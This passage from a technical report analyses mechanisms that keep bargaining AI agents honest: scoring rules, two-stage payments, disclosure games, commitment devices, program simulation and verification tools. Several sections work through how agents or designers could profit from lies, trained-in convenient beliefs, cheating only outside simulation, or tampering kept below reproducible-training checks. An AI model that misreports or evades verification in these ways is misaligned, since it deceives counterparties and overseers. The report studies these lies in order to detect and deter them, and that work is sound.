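Payments can be much smaller if one agent's report rarely changes the decision. In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002), McLean and Postlewaite define an agent's informational size as, roughly, how much its information adds to what the others know together. They show that the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small as the agents' informational size shrinks. Their *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (2002) applies the idea to auctions in which the bidders' information is correlated and affects each other's values. The payments needed to make these bidders honest also become arbitrarily small as their informational size shrinks.

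Two agents that bargain alone are informationally large, since each supplies half of the private information. Their designers could change that by adding, for example, 19 neutral sensors whose readings are each right 75 per cent of the time, as the agents' own are. Nobody would see the sensor readings until both agents had reported. The majority of all 21 readings would then determine who insists.

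Agent 1's report matters only if the other 20 readings split evenly, which happens about 1 per cent of the time, so a lie gains only 0.02 on average. The majority of the sensors is almost always right, which makes it a good check on agent 1's report. A bonus of 0.01 and a fine of 0.03 are enough to deter the lie, compared with a bonus of 1.5 and a fine of 2.5 when two agents with equally good readings check each other.

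The sensor readings have to stay hidden from the agents until they report. If the agents saw them earlier, both would be nearly sure of the state. An agent's own reading would then be little help in predicting what the other had seen, and comparing their reports would reveal little.

### Paying with data

Agents can be rewarded for honest reports with data instead of money, as in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023). The agents all want to estimate the same unknown average, and each can collect measurements at a cost of *c* per measurement. An agent's penalty is the squared error of its estimate plus the total cost of its measurements.

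With 25 agents, a cost of 1 per measurement and measurements with a standard deviation of 10, an agent working alone does best by collecting 10 measurements, for a penalty of 20. If each agent instead collects 2 and they pool all 50, each has a penalty of only 4. But an agent that collects nothing and uses the others' 48 measurements has a penalty of 2.08, so agents can gain by free-riding on a simple pool. Requiring a minimum contribution doesn't solve this, because an agent can submit made-up data and leave it out when it calculates its own average.

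Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by making an agent's reward depend on how well its data fit everyone else's:

1. Each agent submits a dataset, which may be false.
2. For each agent, the mechanism draws a small sample from the other agents' data and returns it unaltered.
3. It compares the average of that sample with the average of the agent's own submission.
4. It adds random noise to the rest of the other agents' data before returning them. The larger the difference between the two averages, the more noise it adds.

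It is then an equilibrium for each agent to collect the recommended amount and submit it honestly, and no agent does worse than it would alone. The total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. The noise is a continuous version of a cut-off because it punishes larger gaps more, instead of triggering a refusal.

With four or fewer agents, the mechanism skips this check and returns all the data unaltered. In the example above, two agents would each collect 5 measurements and have a penalty of 15 instead of 20. Neither gains by falsifying its data, because what it submits doesn't affect the data it receives, and the other agent's conclusions don't affect its penalty.

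A bargaining agent profits when the other side accepts a false figure, so worse data would deter it from misreporting only if it valued accuracy more than a favourable deal. Chen and colleagues also note that their mechanism has other equilibria, in which every agent adds the same constant to its data and subtracts it again from its estimate. Comparing the reports can't reveal this constant or any other error they all share.

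### Scoring a report against the outcome

Designers can avoid that weakness by comparing a report with what actually happens. Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability *b* but reports *b* + *d*, where *d* is its distortion. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under a quadratic score of size *S*, the agent pays *S*(*b* + *d* − *x*)². By its own beliefs, it expects to pay

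*S b*(1 − *b*) + *S d*².

Distorting its report by *d* adds an expected loss of *S d*² to the loss the agent can't avoid. If each unit of distortion gains the agent *g* in the bargain, its net gain is *gd* − *S d*², which is largest when *d* = *g*/(2*S*). For *g* = 1, designers who want to hold the distortion to 0.05 need *S* = 10. The agent still lies a little, but it gains only *g*²/(4*S*) = 0.025. This limit on its gain holds on average, under the agent's own beliefs about the event.

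Two agents can use this score without an outside body if each pays its penalty to the other. An agent's report doesn't affect the payment it receives, so its incentives stay the same. The arrangement is in effect a bet that both agents expect to win if they disagree. In the threat example, with honest reports of 0.5 and 0.2 and *S* = 10, each expects a net profit of 10 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.9.

The formula assumes that the gain rises steadily with the distortion, but in the threat example it jumps. If the agents average their reports, the target can lower the merged value to 0.3 by reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2, and it gains 3 by doing so. With *S* = 10, the penalty for that lie is only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Deterring it would require *S* = 300.

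Smoothing the solution rule therefore makes scores far more effective. Under the smooth rule for Chicken with *T* = 1, an agent that overstates a payoff by *k* gains at most *k*/4. A score of size 2.5 then keeps the agent from overstating the payoff by more than 0.05, as long as someone later observes the payoff.

### The conflict that nobody observes

That condition often isn't met. In the threat example, once the agents share a probability, either the target gives in or the threatener makes no threat. No one then learns whether the threatener would have carried out the threat, so the agents' reports can't be scored. In general, when an agreement prevents a conflict, no one observes the payoffs the conflict would have produced.

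A milder form of the problem arises when agents choose between the two coordinated outcomes in Chicken. Suppose they report a total for each outcome, play the one with the larger merged total, and score only the figure for the outcome they played. Agent 1 can then understate the total for the outcome it likes less, without overstating the total for the one it prefers. If the lie succeeds, they never play the understated outcome, so they never test the false figure.

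Decision markets face the same difficulty. Traders in these markets bet on what would follow from each of several options, and their bets guide someone's choice among them. Bets on the rejected options can't be settled in the normal way. The usual remedy is to choose at random with a small probability, so that every option has some chance of being tried. If an option has a probability *q* of being tried, the organisers multiply its scores by 1/*q*, which gives traders the same average reward for accuracy as if that option were always tried.

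For the coordinated outcomes in Chicken, this remedy reduces the agents' total payoff only slightly. If they play the outcome with the smaller total 5 per cent of the time, they lose on average 5 per cent of the difference between the totals, and they never clash. The smooth rule already gives each outcome some chance, so the agents could use its probabilities to scale their scores.

The remedy is much less attractive when the untested option is conflict, because the agents would sometimes have to enter a conflict deliberately to score their beliefs about it. They can't make this as rare as they like, because the scaled score has a maximum of *S*/*q*. If an agent can pay at most *W*, then *q* must be at least *S*/*W*, and a conflict that causes a loss of *L* adds an expected loss of at least *SL*/*W*.

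| Loss from a conflict | Lowest chance of a deliberate conflict | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The table uses *S* = 10 and *W* = 1,000. In the last two rows, the agents would lose more by testing each other's honesty than they could lose from most lies about Chicken. If the conflict also destroys what the agents would have used to pay, *W* is smaller and *q* has to be larger. No sensible designer would accept the remedy for a catastrophic conflict. The agents would also have to start a pointless fight whenever the random draw required it, and both would want to renegotiate at that moment.

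### Reporting twice

Payoffs raise a further difficulty, because often only the agent that receives a payoff can observe it. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows how a procedure can still use such payoffs. Earlier results had ruled out efficient procedures when each agent's information matters to the others and is independent of theirs. Mezzetti observes that those results implicitly assume that agents don't see their own payoffs from the decision before they make the final payments. He lets the agents report twice:

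1. The agents report their information, and the procedure chooses the outcome with the largest total payoff according to those reports.
2. Each agent experiences the outcome and reports its own payoff from it.
3. Each agent receives a payment equal to the payoff that the other agent reported.

If the second reports are honest, each agent ends up with the total payoff of both. It therefore wants the procedure to pick the outcome with the largest total, and it achieves this by reporting honestly the first time.

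The method works in the safe-or-risky example with β = 1/2, where no rule without payments could use the reports and still keep them honest. Agents with the numbers 0.4 and −0.3 again value the risky option at 0.25 and −0.1. They take it because its total value is 0.15, above the safe option's 0. Agent 1 then pays 0.1 and agent 2 receives 0.25, so each ends up with 0.15. Without this payment, agent 2 would have rejected the risky option, but now it has no reason to lower its number.

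The method also avoids the unobserved-conflict problem, since it uses only the payoffs of the outcome the agents choose. An agent that understates the payoffs of the other outcome works against its own interests, because it bears part of any resulting loss in the total payoff.

In the example, however, an outsider has to pay a net 0.15, as much as the whole gain from the decision. The agents could avoid this by paying each other half of the difference between their reported payoffs, but each would then gain by understating its own. They could instead pay the outsider a fixed fee for joining. If all numbers between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the fees have to total 0.5 to cover the average subsidy. With equal fees of 0.25, about 41 per cent of agents, those with numbers below about −0.18, expect to lose by joining. An agent with the number −1 expects to gain nothing, so it would refuse any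 fee.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, find the same conflict in two-party trade. In their example, the two-stage procedure is efficient and gives both parties a reason to be honest, but it never guarantees that both will want to take part. Agents are more willing to take part when their default outcomes are bad. In Chicken, each agent could pay a fee of 2 and receive a total of about 4, leaving it with about 2, compared with an average of −1 under the crude default policies.

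Another weakness is that an agent neither gains nor loses by lying about its own payoff in the second report, because its payment depends only on what the other agent reports. A slight grudge would be enough to make it report a low payoff to reduce the other's payment. Two agents could also agree to claim enormous payoffs and split the outsider's money. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* modifies the procedure so that an agent strictly prefers an honest second report. However, the modified procedure is no longer subgame perfect, meaning that an agent's plan may not remain its best one at every later point, including after someone has deviated.

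### Agreements that leave beliefs unmerged

Agents that disagree about facts can also bet on those facts instead of settling on one probability. The two agents that are each 90 per cent sure of winning a fight expect 0.6 from it after subtracting its cost of 0.3, so they reject the merged game's even split. Suppose they can find a harmless contest that each is also 90 per cent sure of winning, and agree that the winner takes 0.8 of the prize and the loser 0.2. Because each expects to win, each values this agreement at 0.74 and prefers it to a fight.

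The loser has to accept the result. If it still believed its chance of winning a fight was above one half, it would expect more than 0.2 from fighting and would gain by doing so. That belief is unlikely if both sides regard the contest as a good guide to real strength.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what such agreements look like when two parties share one machine. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

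*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

*P*₁ is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and *E*₁ is the payoff party 1 would now expect from the action. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same for party 2. The machine evaluates each party's payoff by that party's own beliefs, without ever merging the two sets, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs predicted events better.

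In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. An even split would give them 20 each. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No policy with fixed weights can give both of them that much.

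### Whether lying about beliefs pays

Critch assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls this assumption critical because it means each party has heard what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. In the cake example, Alice has a reason to lie if beliefs are private.

Suppose the starting weights are equal. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, and splits it if neither weight is more than twice the other. Bob honestly reports a 10 per cent chance of red.

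| Alice claims that red has a chance of | Alice's weight relative to Bob's if red | If green | Result | Alice really expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 9 | 0.11 | Alice gets all if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | Alice gets all if red, they split if green | 29 | 18 |

Alice gets better odds by hiding her confidence. If the cake looks red, the lie lowers her weight, but she still has enough to win. If it looks green, the lie raises her weight enough for her to keep half of the cake. Bob would have done better with an even split.

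Choosing the weights after the reports doesn't prevent this. If the two parties get no cake without a deal and use the Nash rule, the same lie still raises Alice's expected payoff from 27 to 28.5. If Alice and Bob both claim to think red and green equally likely, the robot sees no difference in their beliefs and always splits the cake, so each gets 20. With equal starting weights, it is even an equilibrium for Alice to report 40 per cent and Bob 60 per cent. Neither can gain by changing its report alone, though each expects 7 less than if both had reported honestly.

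Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem. He expects that a party may overstate what it would get without a deal, or alter its stated beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect it. He also points out that favouring the better predictor makes less sense if that party has simply seen more. Alice might then prefer to give up some weight in exchange for Bob's information.

Parties have less to misreport if their contract can depend directly on facts that will become public. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies bargaining in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out their agreement. In some equilibria where the parties always reach a deal, the deal approaches interim efficiency as the frictions of bargaining vanish, meaning that no other contract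 would be better for every party given what each one knows when they bargain. Under mild conditions, all such efficient deals fall within a solution that Roger Myerson proposed in 1984. This approach only works for information that is revealed by the time the agreement is carried out, and the payoffs of a conflict the parties avoid are never revealed.

Even an honest party may regret a contingent agreement once it starts to lose. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a shared agent in a simulated grid with a goal for each party. Party 1 believed that the agent's moves always succeed, and party 2 believed that they fail 20 per cent of the time. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for party 2's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which had only about a 17 per cent chance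 under party 2's beliefs, it turned towards party 1's goal. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. Party 1 had given that event a probability of zero, so party 1's weight in the agent's decisions fell permanently to zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected to receive at each step. In the first world, party 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Designers could make both parties deposit something valuable with a third party beforehand, but the deposit would have to be worth more than the loser could gain by quitting. When the shared machine controls most of what the parties care about, they may have nothing valuable enough to deposit.

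## Replacing claims with evidence

Cut-offs and payments are ways to deter lies that nobody can detect when an agent sends its report. If an agent can prove part of its model, the other side no longer has to deter lies about that part. Clifton considers such proof better than cheap talk where possible. But an agent that can't lie can still withhold evidence, so the outcome depends on what the other side concludes when it does.

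### How silence becomes informative

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 1. Agent 2 is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of winning a fight. Agent 1 estimates agent 2's chance of winning and offers it that share of the prize. Agent 2 can prove its strength or stay silent, but it can't fake a proof.

1. If every kind of agent 2 stays silent, agent 1 offers the average, 0.5. A strong agent can get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it does.
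2. Silence now means that agent 2 is weak or middling, and agent 1 offers 0.4. A middling agent can get 0.5 with a proof, so it discloses too.
3. Only weak agents are still silent. Agent 1 offers them 0.3, the same as if they had disclosed.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport them. The more the buyer buys, the more commission the salesman earns. Any salesman can get an estimate of his product at least as high as his data justify by showing all of them. Since the buyer's estimates must also be right on average, no salesman can get a higher one. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds.

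Unravelling could solve the problem of the threatener that knowingly left four more bluffs out of the shared record. The target would treat any gap as a hidden bluff if it knew that the threatener could publish a complete record.

### When silence stays ambiguous

The argument depends on Milgrom's buyer being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose only half of the agents in the example can prove their strength, and agent 1 can't tell which. Strong and middling agents with a proof still disclose it. The silent agents now include stronger ones without a proof as well as weak ones, and their average chance of winning is 45 per cent, so agent 1 offers them 0.45. Weak agents gain 0.15 because agent 1 can't tell them from the others, but a strong agent without a proof is offered too little. If fighting reduces its payoff by 0.15, it expects 0.55 from a fight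 and refuses the offer. One encounter in six therefore ends in a fight.

Ronald Dye introduced this kind of doubt in 1985. Later models, surveyed in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), let the amount of evidence vary. For example, an investment manager can leave out the bad years by pretending to have a shorter trading record.

The same problem arises when the other side can check only part of the evidence, as it probably must with a large game model. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Suppose an agent has 20 noisy readings of the same quantity and shows only the three highest, which favour it most. Their average is about 1.47 standard deviations too high. The other side can subtract that amount if it knows there were 20 readings. If there were only five,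 the average of the highest three is about 0.55 standard deviations too high, and subtracting 1.47 would penalise the agent for withholding readings it never had.

Unravelling can stop early for other reasons:

- **Proof is costly.** If it costs 0.15 in the three-type example, strong agents still disclose, but a middling agent would net only 0.35 and prefers the 0.4 that silence brings. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies agents whose observations differ only in age. There, any positive cost prevents full disclosure, and agents with sufficiently old observations stay silent.
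- **The other side has few options.** If agent 1 can offer only an even split or nothing, and offers the split whenever it expects agent 2 to win at least half the time, every kind of agent 2 can stay silent and get the split. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines when a sender can do as well by withholding evidence as it could by committing in advance to what it would reveal.
- **Some agents can't prove which kind they are.** *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the classical results break down in this case. The two versions of agent 1's payoffs in Chicken are an example if the only evidence is a record of its play.

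Clifton cites Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) for a model in which both sides have evidence. An arbitrator must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff from the evidence they submit. The arbitrator can't verify how much each party knows, so the unravelling argument doesn't apply. Shin finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule that accounts for how well informed each party is likely to be.

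Suppose, for example, that a fact decides which agent should insist in Chicken and is equally likely to favour either one. Agent 1 has proof of the truth 80 per cent of the time and agent 2 has it 40 per cent of the time, independently. Each discloses its proof only if the truth favours it. Both stay silent if the truth favours agent 1 and agent 1 lacks proof (a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), or if it favours agent 2 and agent 2 lacks proof (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). When both are silent, the truth therefore favours agent 1 only 25 per cent of the time, so the merging rule should decide for agent 2, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the better-informed agent.

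This rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time. An arbitrator investigating alone would be wrong 20 per cent of the time if it found the truth 60 per cent of the time (the average for the two agents) and otherwise guessed. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, ranks the two approaches the same way in a more general model. However, the designers have to agree that one agent finds the truth 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and each designer would like its own agent to seem poorly informed.

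### Evidence that helps the other side

An agent may also refuse to disclose because the other side could use the information to take more from it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this problem in settings where one party sets the terms. If that party learns the least the other would accept, it offers no more than that. In some equilibria, being able to disclose even leaves the better-informed party worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

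*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example that ends in war. Country 1 proposes how to divide some territory, and if country 2 rejects the proposal, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 could attack it whether or not they go to war. Inspectors who assessed country 2's strength would also discover the weak point.

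In an example with numbers chosen for this report, the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 is strong with probability 0.25, and it wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. A strong country 2 therefore needs an offer of at least 0.7 to accept, and a weak one needs 0.1. Country 1 does best by offering just over 0.1, which only a weak country 2 accepts, so the two go to war whenever country 2 is strong. Country 1 averages about 0.7 this way, whereas an offer that a strong country 2 would accept leaves it with 0.3.

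A strong country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors to confirm its strength, since country 1 would then offer it just over 0.7 instead of fighting for an expected 0.1. But suppose the inspection would also reveal where country 2 is weak. If country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 0.2 and country 2 loses 0.3. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.4. Without an inspection, country 1 has an even chance of guessing right and would lose 0.1 on average, so it won't attack. After an inspection it will, which leaves country 2 with about 0.4. Country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

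Agents may also refuse to look at evidence. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, an agent can choose not to learn what the other has committed to. The other agent then has less reason to commit to high demands, because a commitment can't influence an agent that doesn't see it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because both agents may try it.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

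Country 2 would admit the inspectors if it knew that country 1 had bound itself not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton build a game around this idea:

1. Each player learns its private information, which comes from a common prior.
2. Each submits a *commitment device* without seeing the other's. The device specifies whether to disclose the player's information and how to act, depending on which device the other player submits.
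3. The devices disclose the information or withhold it. They can't disclose anything false.
4. The devices act, using whatever the other side disclosed and a random signal that both players trust.

In equilibrium, both players submit a device that discloses everything to a matching device and then plays an agreed plan. If it meets any other device, it discloses nothing and punishes the other player. In the war example, the plan could forbid an attack and give country 2 a share of 0.75 if it is strong and just over 0.1 if it is weak. A strong country 2 then does better than it would by fighting, a weak one does as well as before, and country 1's average rises from about 0.70 to 0.74.

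DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible plan, including any efficient one, that gives every player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect while being punished. A plan doesn't have to give players a reason to report honestly, because they can't disclose anything false. The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for private trade therefore no longer applies. A buyer and a seller can show each other their true values and complete every worthwhile trade at a price halfway between those values.

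The theorem protects players less than the participation guarantee does because it compares a plan with punishment rather than with the default. If the countries divided the territory according to country 2's chance of winning, country 1 would average 0.65. The theorem allows this plan because country 1 would get only 0.55 if country 2 punished it by rejecting every offer. But country 1 averages 0.70 by default, so it would rather not take part. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the many possible equilibrium plans the players will follow. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) points out that this literature studies equilibria rather than what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

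The theorem also assumes a common prior and known payoffs for every combination of private information, which is a more basic difficulty for agents with different game models. Disclosure can prove that the threatener believes 0.5 and the target believes 0.2, but not which of them is right. They would still need a merging rule, though they could now choose one for its accuracy without worrying about lies.

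### Programs that read each other

The device in the theorem cooperates only with a device that matches it exactly, so two designers whose code differed slightly would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by extending Caspar Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. The other program may simulate it in turn, but the small chance of cooperating unconditionally ensures that this chain ends. If ε is 1 per cent, two such programs go through about 100 levels of simulation on average.

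In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means disclosing private information and carrying out the agreed plan. Each program simulates the other to check that it would do both, and usually punishes it if not. A program must not be able to tell how deep in the chain of simulations it is, or it could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real encounter. A cheating program can still exploit the rare unconditional cooperation, but its expected gain is at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent.

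With several players, the programs need a shared random signal to stop their simulations at the same level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the signal is unnecessary with two players.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, in practice, an agent has to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and that sharing this code may reveal its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send anything that a device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

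### What the available tools can prove

| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Which model a network seems to use | Whether its designer trained it to mislead the tool |
| Reproducible training | That agreed data and code produced a network | Whether someone left out relevant data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular network produced the report from a particular input | Whether the input is genuine |
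| Secure hardware | That the agreed program merged the reports | Whether the reports are honest |

Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, provide evidence that falls well short of proof. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a report matches the agent's real model, and one agent in ten lies, half of the reports it flags as false will be honest. The other side also needs access to the network, and that access may expose a weak point, much as the inspectors did. In June 2026, DiGiovanni listed interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable among the abilities AI systems might develop, so designers shouldn't assume that AI systems already have them.

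In reproducible training, the designers agree on the data, the code and the random starting values, so anyone can repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating all of it takes a lot of computation, so a checker might instead repeat 20 random stages out of 1,000. If the designer tampered with 100 stages, the checker has about an 88 per cent chance of catching it, but only a 2 per cent chance if the designer tampered with one. Parallel hardware can also produce slightly different rounding errors on each run, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a careful designer can escape detection by keeping its tampering within that tolerance.

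A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A designer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its network and later prove that the network with that fingerprint produced the report. Country 2 would benefit from proving its strength this way without revealing where its weak point is, but it would first need trustworthy data about its strength. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the network. That may be practical for one report in a high-stakes negotiation, but probably not for every decision of a large model. The proof would also still be valid if the agent gave the network a doctored observation.

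Secure processors, which cloud companies already rent out, isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement of which program is running. Two agents could send encrypted reports to such a processor, which would merge them, solve the merged game and release only the result. The processor would be the confidential coordinator that the revelation principle requires. However, both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to secure processors have extracted secrets from them. Secure multi-party computation, which DiGiovanni and Clifton mention, is much slower but doesn't need a secure chip. It splits the calculation between the parties so that none of them sees the others' inputs.

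The result can reveal the reports even if the processor hides them. If the processor averages the two reports in the threat example and releases the average of 0.35, the threatener can use its own report of 0.5 to work out that the target reported 0.2. If the processor releases only the decision to give in, the threatener learns only that the target reported more than 0.1. Secrecy also doesn't discourage lying. In Chicken, an agent that distorts its report by one noise unit still gains an average of 0.52 when a secure processor averages the reports.

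Agents could prevent that lie by combining tools. The processor could run each agent's network on agreed inputs and take the report directly from it. But a designer could submit one network and deploy another, and a proof about the first wouldn't show what the second will do. If the agreement only requires a payment, the processor could hold the money and pay it out, so it wouldn't matter which network acts later. If the agreement includes a promise not to attack, the other side would have to keep checking which network is in control.

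### Beliefs trained to be convenient

Even if the right network is in control, its designer may have trained it to hold beliefs that favour it. In Chicken, suppose agent 1's designer trains it so that every reading is one noise unit too high in its own favour. Agent 1 reports what it believes, so it passes any test of honesty, but it still gains 0.52 on average, the same as an agent that lies.

A false belief can lower an agent's own payoff if the agents fail to merge their reports. Under the crude default policy, agent 1 would insist 84 per cent of the time instead of 50, and its average payoff would fall from −1 to about −2.7. The designer can avoid this loss by giving the agent a default policy that corrects for the bias, so the other side would have to inspect the default policy as well as the report.

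Economists have studied a milder form of the problem, in which a sender chooses what to learn before it decides what to disclose. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a finding by Emeric Henry that a sender may do more research in secret than it would in the open, because the receiver suspects it of hiding bad results. The evidence in these models is genuine, even if the sender selects it. A designer who controls an agent's training can also give the agent beliefs that no evidence supports.

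Reproducible training helps if the designers agree on the data and method before they know which beliefs would favour them. Scoring reports against later events also helps, because the score depends on what happens, not on whether the agent was sincere. With a quadratic score of size 10, a designer who trains its agent to be wrong by 0.3 about a probability should expect an extra loss of 0.9, although the agent expects none. Scoring doesn't work for a conflict that the agreement prevents, because there is no outcome to score.

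Trained preferences are harder to deal with because an agent that reports them may be telling the truth. A designer could train an agent to dislike yielding, and a proof that it has this preference would be correct. The other side can't ignore every deliberately trained preference, since that would also rule out surrogate goals, which can make conflict less harmful. To distinguish surrogate goals from preferences trained to gain an advantage, it would have to know what the agent would have demanded with its original preferences.

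## Testing the whole procedure for profitable lies

Designers who have chosen a report format, a merging rule, a solution rule and a cut-off still don't know whether the combination works, because each part changes the incentives the others create. In Chicken, for example, a milder clash weakened the cut-off and left both agents worse off. The most direct check is to train an agent to cheat the finished procedure and measure how much it gains.

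### The designers' game

Clifton's appendix treats the choice of policies as a game between the two designers:

1. Chance selects an environment *G*, which fixes the true payoffs.
2. Each agent receives private data, *X*₁ or *X*₂, and estimates its own model of *G* from them.
3. The agents' policies, *s* and *t*, turn these data into everything the agents do, including what they report, whether they accept the other's report and how they finally act.
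4. Each designer receives the payoff that these actions bring in *G*, whatever the merged game predicted.

Designer 1's payoff is the average over all of these random draws:

*V*₁(*s*, *t*) = E[*u*₁(*s*(*X*₁), *t*(*X*₂); *G*)].

The two policies form an equilibrium if neither designer could raise its own average payoff by training a different policy. Clifton assumes that the designers know each other's payoffs and can accurately learn the value of every pair of policies during training.

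Clifton wants the procedure to beat the default policies, and how hard that is depends on which defaults the designers count. If they count only the crude policies in Chicken, the procedure has to beat an average payoff of −1. If they also count "always insist" and "always yield", one designer can choose "always insist" and the other "always yield", which is an equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 1. No procedure can give both designers more than that, because the two payoffs in Chicken never add up to more than 4.

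The table shows the designers' game for Chicken with a clash payoff of −10 and a cut-off of 2.68, in which each designer chooses among three policies. The fitted liar is the best reply to an honest partner. It reports 0.70 in its own favour when its reading favours it and 1.34 when it doesn't. If the two reports cancel exactly, the agents toss a coin.

| | Agent 2 always refuses | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 uses fitted lies |
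|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 always refuses** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| **Agent 1 is honest** | −1, −1 | 1.66, 1.66 | 1.17, 2.54 |
| **Agent 1 uses fitted lies** | −1, −1 | 2.54, 1.17 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, both agents always refuse, and neither designer can gain by switching alone because a single refusal sends both agents back to their defaults. In the other, both agents lie and average 2 each, more than an honest pair, because the reports of two fitted liars never differ by more than the cut-off. Mutual lying therefore meets Clifton's aim if the crude policies are the only defaults. But whenever the two readings favour the same outcome, the liars choose the opposite one, which does no harm here only because the true totals are equal.

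The lying equilibrium also depends on the designers having considered only a few policies. A liar that reports 0.75 instead of 0.70 averages 2.25 against the fitted liar, so adding that policy eliminates the equilibrium. Designers who claim to have found an equilibrium should say which policies they searched.

Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* applies the same idea to existing language models. It uses the average payoffs from recorded bargaining between 13 models to define a game in which two stakeholders, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to bargain for them. In the only equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A platform could raise the total payoff by about 30 per cent by recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to stakeholders who follow the advice. The vouchers would cost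 about 10 per cent of the original total.

A simpler remedy is to restrict both sides to one company's models. Allowing only Gemini models raises the total by 11 per cent, but only if the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. Otherwise, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose that model and do worse than with no restriction. Designers who agree on a list of permitted reporting policies face the same risk, so they should check the worst equilibrium the list allows as well as the one they hope for.

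### Training a liar

Designers can estimate what a lie would gain by fixing one side as honest and training the other to exploit it:

1. They fix agent 2's policy, so that it reports what it believes and follows the agreed rules.
2. They train agent 1 to maximise its own average payoff. It may choose any report, refuse to merge, or break the agreement afterwards.
3. They run the trained agent in environments it hasn't met before, and run an honest pair in the same environments for comparison.
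4. They swap the roles, because the rules or the environments may favour one side.

The test should record the liar's gain, the honest agent's payoff compared with its default, and how often the agents refuse. In the Chicken example, these results depend heavily on which lies can be found through training.

A search that lets the lie depend on the agent's reading finds the fitted lie, which gains the agent 0.88. A search limited to constant lies finds no profitable one, which makes the procedure seem safe. The fitted lie hardly changes the refusal rate (5.7 per cent instead of 5.8), so designers who watched only that figure would miss it. The honest partner still gets 2.17 more than under the crude default policies, but 0.75 less than if both agents had ignored their readings and insisted with probability 1/12.

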